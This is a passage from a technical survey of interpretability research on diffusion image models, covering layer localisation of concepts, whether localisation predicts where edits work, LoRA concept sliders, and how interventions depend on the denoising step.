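Swapping the prompt and restoring a layer can identify different layers. Suppose two distant layers both receive "Van Gogh", and either is enough to produce the style. Restoring either one brings the style back, so tracing finds both. Swapping the prompt in only one leaves the style intact, because the other still supplies it. If the style needs both layers, restoring one is not enough, but swapping the prompt in one removes the style, so only the swap finds them. LocoGen would also miss two redundant layers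 that are far apart, because it tests only groups of neighbouring layers. For groups of five in SDXL, it tests 66 of about 12 million possible combinations.

LocoGen also tests only cross-attention layers, so it can find where a word enters the image but not which other layers turn the word into brushstrokes. To narrow the search within the chosen layers, the group switched off 50 to 100 of 1,280 key or value outputs, the kind of neuron that NeMo switched off to stop copying. This weakened an artist's style but also lowered image quality.

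The group edited the weights by applying a TIME-style formula to only the chosen layers. This worked in the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL but failed in DeepFloyd, even though swapping the prompt in DeepFloyd's chosen layers had worked. DeepFloyd's text encoder lets every word draw on the words after it, whereas the edit changes only the last token of the subject. So finding the layers that control a concept doesn't guarantee that a given edit to them will work.

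### Different transformers, different layers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, avoided testing every group of layers by first measuring how much each block draws from the relevant words. The contribution of word $j$ to image patch $i$ is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_h a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O\Big\|_2$$

where $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the word's value vector and $W^h_O$ is the head's output matrix. The group averages this over patches, prompts and starting noises, ranks the blocks, and swaps in a neutral prompt at the highest-ranked ones. "The Batman walking through a desert" becomes "a character walking through a desert", for example.

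The test covered artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and nudity or violence. Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, swapping the prompt in two of 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals were much harder to remove. A weak signal from the remaining blocks might be enough to draw a giraffe but not Batman, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that FLUX stores animals in more places.

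The number of blocks involved also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, four of the 28 blocks were enough to remove about 80% of artists' styles, but removing Picasso's typically took six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues suggest that detailed, textured styles involve more blocks than abstract ones. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from asking GPT-4o to compare groups of artists and from looking at examples.

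Ranking blocks by attention score is a good shortcut but doesn't always find the most effective ones. In a test of every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α, the best run lowered the CLIP score for style by 0.0232. The six highest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0194, and finding them took about 1/28 of the time.

A large signal can also be unrelated to the concept being studied. In a text-to-image transformer, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) localises attributes such as hair curliness and season to block 18 and tests this by removing the block's update. The largest values in that update fell on about 1% of image patches, whose content was unrelated to the attribute.

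LocoGen's procedure doesn't transfer directly to models with joint attention, because their text vectors change from block to block. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) instead zeroes the keys and values in three consecutive layers at a time and measures how much worse the images match 100 ordinary captions. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX. Since the captions were random, this test identifies layers that matter for following text in general, not for any particular concept.

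An early layer can have that kind of influence simply because all later layers depend on it. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that even mildly disturbing the first block, which processes the text, produces plausible images that no longer match the prompt. Such a block would look important for nearly every concept, even if it stored none of them.

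*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended Zarei's approach to visual autoregressive models, which, like diffusion models, build an image in stages from coarse to fine. Ranking layers alone proved imprecise, so the researchers ranked combinations of layer, stage and image position. Swapping the prompt at the top 5% of these combinations reduced nudity detections in the Infinity-8B model from 211 to 55, but it also made ordinary images considerably worse, raising the Fréchet Inception Distance from 29 to 52. The equivalent for a diffusion model would score each layer separately at each denoising step.

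### Do the layers that localisation finds make the best places to edit?

Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to remove an artist's style. This worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, did less damage to other concepts, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. But they didn't compare it with fine-tuning five randomly chosen blocks, and changing fewer weights might protect other concepts regardless of which blocks are changed.

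*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) tested random layers in a study of details that the prompt leaves open, such as the gender of "a person". Swapping prompts may not reveal how a model fills in such details, because adding the word "man" can change the computation. Simple classifiers could usually distinguish activations produced by open prompts from those produced by explicit ones, with 57% to 89% accuracy depending on the attribute.

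The group therefore generated images from open prompts, labelled the results and trained classifiers to predict the label from each layer's activations. They then steered the model by adding the classifier's direction to the layers where prediction was most accurate. In SDXL, they steered 100 pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama:

| Self-attention layers steered | Success | Similarity to the original image |
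|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate classifiers | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Choosing the layers clearly helped, at least for this one target. But intervening on random layers also changed the original pictures less, so it may have done worse partly because the intervention was weaker.

Another of the group's experiments shows that the best layers depend on the kind of edit. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they steered or fine-tuned either self-attention or cross-attention layers to make generated people more balanced. These are again the distances from an even split:

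| Attribute | Unedited | Steering, cross-attention | Steering, self-attention | Fine-tuning, cross-attention | Fine-tuning, self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.535 | 0.463 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 | 0.449 | 0.524 |

Self-attention was better for steering in all three cases, as the classifier results had suggested. For fine-tuning, it was better only for gender, and for age it made the imbalance slightly worse than in the unedited model. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention determines these details, but that conclusion wasn't a reliable guide to where to change the weights.

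The layer to edit can also differ from the layer that best represents the concept. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) updates only the first block of the text encoder, but its method balanced erasure and preservation best when the training target came from the encoder's final layers.

Language models provide a more direct test. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and edited each fact at several of them. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit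 success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Edits could overwrite a fact at layers where tracing had found little sign of it.

Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, which measures what information a layer's activations carry. But an edit only has to change the output, and many layers may be able to do that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes localisation as a standard first step but warns that transformers may represent the same information in many components. UCE and ConceptPrune showed that diffusion models also offer several places to intervene.

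No published study appears to have repeated Hase's concept-by-concept test on a diffusion model. The closest is the DiffQuickFix comparison, in which tracing and editing both pointed to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder. But tracing pointed to that layer for every concept, so the comparison can't show whether differences in tracing between concepts predict where each is easiest to edit. DeepFloyd and PixArt-α would be better test cases, because different concepts depend on different layers in those models. A researcher could edit each concept at every layer and check whether the edits work best at the layers identified by localisation.

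## How do concept sliders turn an attribute up and down?

UCE and TIME rewrite a model's weights once, and every later image reflects the edit at the same strength. A concept slider also changes the weights, but the user sets the size and sign of the change for each image. One slider can make a face slightly older, much older or younger. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues developed the method mainly on SDXL in *Concept Sliders* (2023).

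### A small change to many weights

A slider is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Each layer's original matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

A layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has about 1.6 million weights. A rank-4 adapter for that layer has only 10,240, because $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows. Training finds $\Delta W$ once, and the user then chooses $\alpha$ for each image, using a negative value to reverse the edit.

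For a layer input $h$, the adapter adds $\alpha BAh$ to the output. With rank 1, this becomes $\alpha\,b\,(a^Th)$, which shifts the layer's output along $b$ in proportion to how well the input matches $a$. Bau's group edited rules in GANs with an update of the same form, but calculated it for one layer and one chosen rule. Gradient training fits a slider across many layers at once.

### Training from opposed prompts

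To make an age slider, the group takes a target concept $c_t$ ("person") and two opposed prompts, $c_+$ ("old person") and $c_-$ ("young person"). The aim is to make images that look old more likely and images that look young less likely:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x \mid c_t) \propto P(x \mid c_t)\left(\frac{P(c_+ \mid x)}{P(c_- \mid x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Bayes' rule turns the fraction into a ratio of image probabilities, $P(x \mid c_+)/P(x \mid c_-)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, the gradient of the log probability, so the ratio becomes a difference between two noise predictions. The frozen model supplies the training target:

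$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(x_t, c_t) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c_+) - \epsilon(x_t, c_-)\big]$$

Training adjusts the adapter until the model produces this target from the prompt "person" alone. The formula resembles classifier-free guidance but uses an opposing prompt instead of an empty one.

A single pair of prompts often changes other attributes too. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model draws "old person" as a man more often than "young person". If we describe each prediction by an age part and a gender part, the difference might be (2, 0.8), and the slider would change gender as well as age. The group therefore adds a set $\mathcal{P}$ of attributes to preserve and puts each one into both prompts:

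$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(x_t, c_t) + \eta \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \big[\epsilon(x_t, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon(x_t, (c_-, p))\big]$$

"Old woman" minus "young woman" might give (2, 0), because the gender part cancels. The same happens with "old man" and "young man".

The age slider changed race or gender in 10% of images when trained with these terms and in 36% when trained without them. Removing the low-rank limit raised the figure from 10% to 19% and the LPIPS distance from the original image from 0.06 to 0.23.

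### Training from pairs of pictures

Some attributes, such as the shape of an eyebrow, are hard to put into words. For these, Gandikota and colleagues use pairs of images, $x^A$ before the change and $x^B$ after it. They add noise $\epsilon$ to both and minimise

$$\|\epsilon_{-}(x^A_t) - \epsilon\|^2 + \|\epsilon_{+}(x^B_t) - \epsilon\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_-$ is the model's prediction with the adapter subtracted and $\epsilon_+$ its prediction with the adapter added. A weight change that helps reconstruct something common to both pictures helps with one sign and tends to hurt with the other. The loss therefore favours what differs between them.

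An eye-size slider trained this way enlarged the eyes by 175%, close to the 184% in the training pairs, with an LPIPS distance of 0.06. Custom Diffusion, which fine-tunes cross-attention on example images, enlarged them by 97% and changed the picture much more (LPIPS 0.23). It also picked up irrelevant traits from the examples, such as blonde hair.

### Why the adapter starts late

During generation, the group leaves the adapter off for the first denoising steps so the unmodified model can set the layout, then switches it on for the rest. In SDXL, setting the layout takes about the first 30% of the steps, according to *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025).

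In a test on 2,500 images, switching the slider on later kept the picture closer to the original but weakened the edit. The best compromise was to switch it on between timesteps 850 and 750, counting down from 1,000. Starting late also allowed larger values of $\alpha$ before the picture lost its structure, but it probably makes attributes that depend on the layout harder to change.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because an adapter that starts later is also active for fewer steps. Asyrp, the h-space method, used nearly the opposite schedule, editing from the start and stopping partway.

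### How strong and how selective are the edits?

The group compared sliders with prompt-to-prompt editing and with a method that adds a second prompt partway through generation. The first number in each cell is the gain in CLIP similarity to a description of the edit, and the second is the LPIPS distance from the original image:

| Attribute | Slider | Prompt-to-prompt | Added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
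| Age | 3.93 / 0.06 | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 |
| Hair | 5.59 / 0.10 | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 |
| Rust | 7.60 / 0.09 | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 |

Sliders changed the rest of the picture least in every row of the table, though the margin was small for the sky. Each slider was tested at only one strength, so the table can't show how smoothly the attribute changes as the strength is adjusted.

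Sliders can also repair defects. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of SDXL images and in 22% of images made with a "fix hands" slider. Unlike the GAN repair, which switched off faulty units, the slider needed only a pair of prompts describing good and bad hands.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *CompSlider*, Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025) scored generated faces with a separate classifier. Raising a concept slider raised the score for the intended attribute in 73% of comparisons, but other attributes changed in 27% of cases. With their own method, the figures were 81% and 14%. The two methods ran on different image models, so the comparison is not very precise.

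*VIBE* (2026) describes using SDXL sliders to make training pairs for an image editor. To limit side effects, it rejected pairs in which the person's gender changed, or in which a slider for something other than age changed the apparent age by more than three years.

Opposed prompts can also fail to produce a usable direction. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) tried to control which side of a picture the light comes from, measured as the difference in brightness between the right and left halves. On SDXL, the lighting changed in a consistent order in only 33.5% of runs with a concept slider. Their own sliders, which learn from image measurements instead of prompts, reached 98.9%. Part of that lead comes from training on nearly the same measurement that the test used. A comparison on FLUX.1-dev is more informative about the prompts, because both targets used the same adapter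 design and training data. The prompt-based target barely moved the lighting (0.010 on their scale), while the measurement-based target moved it by 3.07.

### Equal steps, unequal changes

The weights change in proportion to $\alpha$, but the picture doesn't. Even two linear layers in a row give a squared term:

$$(W_2 + \alpha\Delta_2)(W_1 + \alpha\Delta_1) = W_2W_1 + \alpha\,(W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2W_1) + \alpha^2\,\Delta_2\Delta_1$$

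A real network has many more layers, with nonlinear steps between them, and runs repeatedly on its own output.

Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) found in *FreeSliders* that equal steps in strength could skip whole age ranges. The useful range also differed between concepts, and the usual test range of −3 to 3 could miss it entirely. They criticise the CLIP gain used in the table above because a slider that jumps abruptly can score higher than one that changes the picture smoothly. Choosing the range and spacing separately for each concept raised their overall score for concept sliders from 2.26 to 3.11.

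Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, report the same problem in newer editing models. Some stretches of a slider do nothing, others change the picture suddenly, and moving the slider forward can partly undo the edit. They trained an adapter for the transformer FLUX.2-Klein to make visible change proportional to the slider setting. This worked almost perfectly for a few images and instructions, but less well with more of them. They therefore also measure how each edit responds to the slider and adjust the spacing of its settings to match. So there may be no single slider scale that produces even changes in every picture.

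### Combining sliders

To combine sliders, a user adds their weight changes:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha_1\Delta W_1 + \alpha_2\Delta W_2 + \dots$$

Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 sliders and report no loss of image quality, but their evidence is example pictures. The sliders' effects interact for the same reason that a single slider's effect isn't linear. With two sliders, the product of two layers contains terms in $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, so the effect of one slider can depend on the setting of the other.

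Chen and colleagues tested combinations of five of their own sliders, for brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint. They tried every pair and triple, in all combinations of directions. All the active attributes moved in the right direction in 96.7% of images with two sliders and 86.1% with three. When they also required each change to be about the right size, with little effect on anything else, only 45.2% and 15.1% passed. This suggests that combining 50 sliders with precise control of each would be very hard.

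In an example from Zhu and colleagues, applying a smile slider before an age slider gave a closed smile, and the reverse order gave an open one. The order couldn't matter if both changes were added to the weights together, because addition gives the same result in either order. The difference presumably comes from applying the sliders one after the other.

### What a slider moves, and what it leaves unknown

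| | GAN latent direction | h-space direction | Concept slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The random vector | Bottleneck activations | Weights in many layers |
| What the strength multiplies | A fixed shift | A shift, either fixed or computed from the image | A fixed change to the weights |
| Across denoising steps | Only one pass | Often a separate shift for each step, though one average shift can work | Same weight change whenever the adapter is on |

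None of the three guarantees that the picture changes linearly. A slider's weight change is the same at every step, but its effect on the activations varies because $\alpha BAh$ depends on the input $h$.

A slider controls an attribute without showing which units produce it. The low rank limits how many directions the adapter can add to a layer's output, but a single direction can involve all 1,280 channels. The adapter also changes many layers together. For their CASL baseline, He and colleagues followed the original concept slider set-up, which adapts linear and convolutional layers in the U-Net but not cross-attention. Later sliders from Gandikota's group adapt cross-attention layers instead. Both kinds work, so a successful slider is no better evidence of where an attribute is located than successful concept removal is.

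In FreeSliders, Ezra and colleagues keep the weights frozen. At each step after the first few, they run the model on all three prompts and apply the target formula directly. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this gave a slightly wider range of edits than concept sliders (2.85 against 2.54, well within the spread of the results) and changed the picture less (an LPIPS distance of 0.018 against 0.062). Each image took 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but the method needed no training. The control therefore comes largely from the difference between the noise predictions, and the adapter mainly stores that difference in a convenient form.

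Sliders carry over between related models. Gandikota and Bau trained them on SDXL and used them unchanged in four faster versions that need only a few steps. The age slider changed the CLIP score by 20.4% in SDXL and by 17.8% to 27.1% in the faster versions. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the faster versions keep SDXL's representations of concepts. These versions were made by adjusting SDXL's weights, so the result may not extend to a model trained from scratch.

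### Sliders without named attributes

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, find sliders without being told what to control. They generate about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and compute a CLIP vector $\phi$ for the clean prediction at each step. The directions $v_i$ come from a principal component analysis of these vectors. For each direction, the group trains a separate adapter, usually of rank 1, to minimise

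$$1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that the adapter makes to the CLIP vector. Finding 64 sliders takes under two hours on one graphics card.

Most of the tests used SDXL-DMD, a four-step version of SDXL that tends to produce similar pictures from different starting noise. Switching on three random sliders per image gave results that people judged more diverse than the model's ordinary output in 72.4% of comparisons. With a general set of sliders trained on many prompts, the Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 15.52 to 12.12, close to 11.72 for full SDXL. The group also found sliders in FLUX Schnell, a transformer, but shows only examples. In SDXL-DMD, leaving the sliders off for the first of the four steps gave subtler edits that preserved the layout, as it had before.

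Haas and colleagues had applied the same kind of analysis to the bottleneck activations of a face model. SliderSpace applies it to CLIP vectors, so its directions reflect differences that CLIP represents as well as variation in the generator's images. Analysing the clean predictions directly produced sliders that mostly changed colour, texture and shape. Using FaceNet, a face-recognition model, produced sliders for finer facial attributes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the sliders from example images and sometimes got them wrong.

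### Copying controls from a GAN

StyleGAN is a GAN that turns the random vector into one scale factor for each channel, and these factors form StyleSpace. Changing one factor turns a single channel up or down. Gandikota and colleagues chose three StyleGAN3 channels that affected the cheekbones, the width of the left side of the face and the distance between the eyes. They scaled each channel to generate before-and-after faces, then trained sliders on the pairs.

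This is the most literal transfer from GAN units to diffusion models, but only the visible effect transfers. The slider is trained on pictures, so it could have learned the same change from an artist's drawings. StyleGAN's channel 77 controls cheekbones, but that is no reason to expect a cheekbone channel in SDXL. The evidence that the transfer works is limited to examples.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, transfer StyleSpace controls into h-space instead of the weights. The controls again come from a GAN, StyleGAN2. An automatic method groups its channels by their effects, and a vision-language model keeps the groups with a recognisable meaning. Training then takes four steps:

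1. Reconstruct a real photograph with StyleGAN2, and make a second version with one channel changed.
2. Add the same noise to the photograph and both GAN images, and pass each through the diffusion model's U-Net.
3. Measure the change in bottleneck activations between the two GAN images, and transfer it to the activations for the photograph. Comparing the photograph directly with the edited GAN image would include StyleGAN2's reconstruction errors.
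4. Train one network to predict this change from the channel edit, the timestep and the photograph's activations.

To apply an edit, the method rotates the bottleneck vector $h$ without changing its length:

$$\tilde h = \|h\|\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} + \sin\theta\;e\right)$$

Here $e$ is a direction at right angles to $h$, and $\theta$ is the predicted size of the edit. The group keeps the length of $h$ fixed because ordinary addition can disrupt the match between the bottleneck and the skip connections, which causes visible flaws.

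On faces, the Fréchet Inception Distance was 26.8, compared with 53.9 for Asyrp. The score for how well the controls separate attributes was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the next best method. But StyleGAN2 had already separated those attributes, so the score isn't evidence that the diffusion model has matching units. The predicted direction also varies with the image and timestep, whereas a StyleSpace control always changes the same channel.

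## Why does a unit's effect depend on the denoising step?

Concept sliders and Asyrp intervene on nearly opposite schedules. The same intervention acts on a barely formed image at high noise and on a nearly finished one later, so a unit's effect on trees, for example, is no longer a single number.

### A third index

In a GAN, the average causal effect depends on the units $U$ and the concept $c$. In a diffusion model it also depends on the set of steps $S$ at which the experimenter forces the units:

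$$\delta_{U \to c}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[s_c(x^{\text{on}}_S)] - \mathbb{E}\,[s_c(x^{\text{off}}_S)]$$

Here $x^{\text{on}}_S$ is the final image from a run that forces the units on at the steps in $S$ and does not modify them at other steps. The image $x^{\text{off}}_S$ comes from the same starting noise, but with the units forced off at the steps in $S$.

Averaging over steps can hide opposite effects. As an invented example, suppose a model takes four steps, and forcing some units at one step at a time changes the tree area by these percentage points:

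| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |

The units might help to place trees in early denoising steps but blur their outlines in later ones, so that the segmenter no longer recognises them. Averaging the effect over all steps would then make the units seem unrelated to trees.

Forcing the units at every step gives a different number, which may not equal the sum of the four. For example, if either of two steps is enough to establish a tree, turning the units off at only one of them changes nothing, but turning them off at both removes the tree.

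For a small change $d$ to the units at step $t$, with deterministic sampling, the change in the finished image is approximately

$$\Delta x_0 \approx P_t\,k_t\,J_t\,d$$

$J_t$ describes how the network turns the change in the units into a change in the noise estimate. The sampler multiplies that change by $k_t$, which combines its effects on both terms of the DDIM update, and $P_t$ describes what the remaining steps do to the altered image. All three vary over the run. For example, when a step raises the signal fraction $\alpha$ by 0.01, $k_t$ is −0.052 if $\alpha$ starts at 0.10 but only −0.014 if it starts at 0.50. A unit with the same influence on the noise estimate would move the next image almost four times as far at the earlier step.

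### A prompt that adds glasses early and removes them later

Opposite effects occur in practice, at least for prompts. A negative prompt names something the picture should not contain. It replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so the sampler subtracts the noise estimate for the negative prompt.

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tested negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps. In one example, using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps put glasses on a face that otherwise had none. Negative prompts applied in the middle of a run removed objects as intended.

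Their explanation is that the early image contains no glasses to cancel. Subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern from a plain area leaves a glasses-shaped mark, much as adding one would, and the model then tends to turn that mark into glasses. In tests with five pairs of prompts, the negative prompt pushed the positive prompt's noise estimate towards the unwanted object.

Ban and colleagues also suggest that the push has momentum, because noise estimates at consecutive steps have a cosine similarity of up to 99.5%. This similarity is weaker evidence, since consecutive estimates describe much the same noise and would probably be similar anyway. The evidence for the reversal itself is a few example images, with no success rate. Still, *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) treats the effect as useful for steering a model towards unusual pictures.

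When a negative prompt started also affected how long it had to last. In one case, removing an object took about ten steps when the prompt started at the first step, but only about four when it started at the sixth. Starting after the eleventh step didn't work. Across a larger set of prompts, using negative prompts only from step 5 to step 15 was about 85% as successful at removing objects as using them throughout, as judged by GPT-4V.

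Nobody appears to have shown a similar reversal for a single unit. But a unit that adds a faint pattern to the noise estimate could plausibly behave the same way, so an experimenter shouldn't assume that its effect has the same sign at every step.

### Coarse content before detail

The usual explanation for such timing effects is that diffusion models settle the broad content of a picture before its details. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, described this order in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio:

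$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

The first experiment added noise to face photographs without using a model. At low noise, two noisy copies of one photograph looked much more alike than noisy copies of two different photographs. This difference disappeared as the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 1 to 0.01, so most of the recognisable content is lost in that range.

Choi and colleagues then added noise to a photograph and let a trained model generate a picture from the result. When generation started at a ratio below 0.01, the picture shared only coarse properties with the photograph, such as its overall colours. Between 0.01 and 1 it shared recognisable content, and above 1 it was almost identical. They called these ranges the coarse, content and clean-up stages. In terms of $\alpha$, the content stage runs from about 0.01 to 0.5.

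The three stages are a hypothesis about what the model learns at each noise level. Training based on this hypothesis put less weight on the clean-up stage, and image quality improved on all five datasets. On bird photographs with 250 steps, the Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 10.26 to 6.32. This supports the idea that the low-noise levels had received too much weight in training, but it doesn't show that the network has separate units for each stage.

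### When does a concept become fixed?

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured the timing of individual concepts. They start a run with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", then switch at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person" for the remaining steps. A vision-language model checks whether the person in the finished image is old. The success rate over 100 starting noises is $C(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the time of the switch, running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image).

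The group summarises each curve by its crossing points:

$$\tau_q = \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \geq q\}$$

This is the latest moment at which a switch still succeeds with probability $q$. A larger value means that the concept becomes fixed earlier.

The study covered five models and about 800 concept descriptions. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour became fixed early. Age and gender generally followed around the middle of the run, and accessories such as glasses remained changeable for longer. These are the average crossing points for accessories:

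| Model | 50% success | 70% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In SDXL, a new prompt could still add an accessory half the time after 59% of the denoising schedule had passed. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the 50% point for physical traits was 0.69, much earlier than for accessories.

The two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, generally fixed concepts earlier than the others, and their success rates fell more sharply. The transformer architecture alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the study groups PixArt-α, a transformer trained as an ordinary diffusion model, with the two U-Nets. But the rectified-flow models also combine text and image in joint attention, so the training method may not be the only cause. The comparison also uses each model's own timestep scale, and the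 same $\tau$ can mean different amounts of noise in different models. Repeating the comparison at matched signal-to-noise ratios would show how much of the gap remains.

Context also changed how late a concept could be added. In SDXL, a baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop, while a teenager could be added later at the bus stop. Hospital scrubs had to be added earlier on a street than in a hospital. Unusual combinations generally had to be added earlier, perhaps because the model had otherwise already begun to draw something more typical of the scene. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "female" and "sketch" could both be added later when requested together than when either was requested alone.

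The measurements seem fairly robust. Four vision-language models gave similar curves for animals, and rewording the prompts changed the success rates slightly but not the overall pattern. However, when the neutral prompt kept producing the concept, the group added the concept as a negative prompt, which may have affected the timing. If the switch came early, the negative prompt would have been active for only the first few steps, which is when Ban and colleagues saw a negative prompt create the object.

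### Adding and removing have different deadlines

Sammani and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting with the concept in the prompt and switching to the neutral prompt. Removal tended to stop working much earlier in the run than insertion did. They treat this as a secondary result because the removal curves were less stable and harder to compare across concepts.

The difference matters for the average causal effect, which combines an insertion and an ablation. If $x$ is the image from an unmodified run, the effect splits into two parts:

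$$\delta_{U \to c}(S) = \big(\mathbb{E}[s_c(x^{\text{on}}_S)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x^{\text{off}}_S)]\big)$$

If units behave like prompts, forcing them on midway through a run may still add trees at a step where forcing them off no longer removes any. The combined effect at that step would be positive, although the existing trees no longer depended on the units. Separately reporting the effects of forcing units on and forcing them off would avoid this confusion.

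Switching the prompt partway through denoising gives only indirect evidence about what units do. The new prompt can change thousands of activations in many layers, and here it stays in place for the rest of the run. If a late switch fails, the new prompt can't add the concept in the remaining steps, but a strong intervention on the right units still might.

Sammani and colleagues found that style became fixed early, yet Tinaz and colleagues changed style most successfully by adding features in the middle stage. The two studies used different models and measures of success, but part of the explanation may be that "fixed" means a prompt can no longer change the style, while some other interventions still can.

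### Suppressing features at chosen steps

Mazur and colleagues suppressed a group of text-side features for "cat" in FLUX.1-schnell, which makes an image in four steps and keeps separate text and image activations in its first blocks. They multiplied the features' activations by −30 in either the first two steps or the last two. This removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 images when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two.

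The group had predicted this from their layer-by-layer analysis, in which the main source of contributions shifted from the prompt to the image during denoising. On average, text-side sources supplied 89.9% of the total contribution to selected image features at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The shift was similar in FLUX.1-dev but weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where text still supplied about 36% at the end. A late intervention on text features might therefore work better in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the comparison did not include the early-and-late suppression test.

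This is probably the clearest evidence that a learned feature's effect depends on the step, but it covers only text-side features. Once the image activations represent a cat, the model may no longer depend on the word, and suppressing image-side cat features in the last two steps could still have an effect. Multiplying the features by −30 also strongly reverses them rather than switching them off, so the 72.2% may overstate how much the model normally depends on them.

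The large effect of an early ablation isn't necessarily specific to the chosen features. *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (2026) added fresh noise at different points in the runs of a small image model and found that the same disturbance generally changed the final image less the later it came. An early ablation can therefore look important partly because any early disturbance has more time to spread.

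Strong activity at a step also doesn't prove that the activity matters there, so the step with the strongest activation may be a poor choice for an ablation. *Attention sinks* are positions that attract an unusually large share of a transformer's attention. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that they are strongest early in denoising, but that removing them then didn't make images match their prompts less well (the CLIP score was 0.3294, compared with 0.3288 for the unmodified model). Removing them only in the middle or only at the end made just as little difference.

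### Does a unit mean the same thing at every step?

A unit could respond to trees at every denoising step and still have different effects, because $J_t$, $k_t$ and $P_t$ change between steps. It could also respond to different things at different steps, and a single label would then be wrong for part of the run.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* provides some evidence from a bottleneck layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers sampled the layer's activations at six points in a 50-step run, roughly ten steps apart, and gave each channel the same average and spread at every point. Using each sample unchanged to predict the next explained 57% of the variance. Copying in this way explains $2\rho - 1$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between a channel's values at neighbouring samples, so 57% corresponds to a correlation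 of about 0.79. A fitted linear map, which can combine channels, explained 67%.

So channels in this layer keep much, but not all, of their pattern from one sample to the next. The activations changed most in character during the first 10 to 15 steps, and after that they differed mainly in scale. The change in scale alone would affect dissection. A fixed activation threshold would select a different share of the image at different steps, and forcing a unit to the same constant at every step would be a mild intervention at some steps and a severe one at others.

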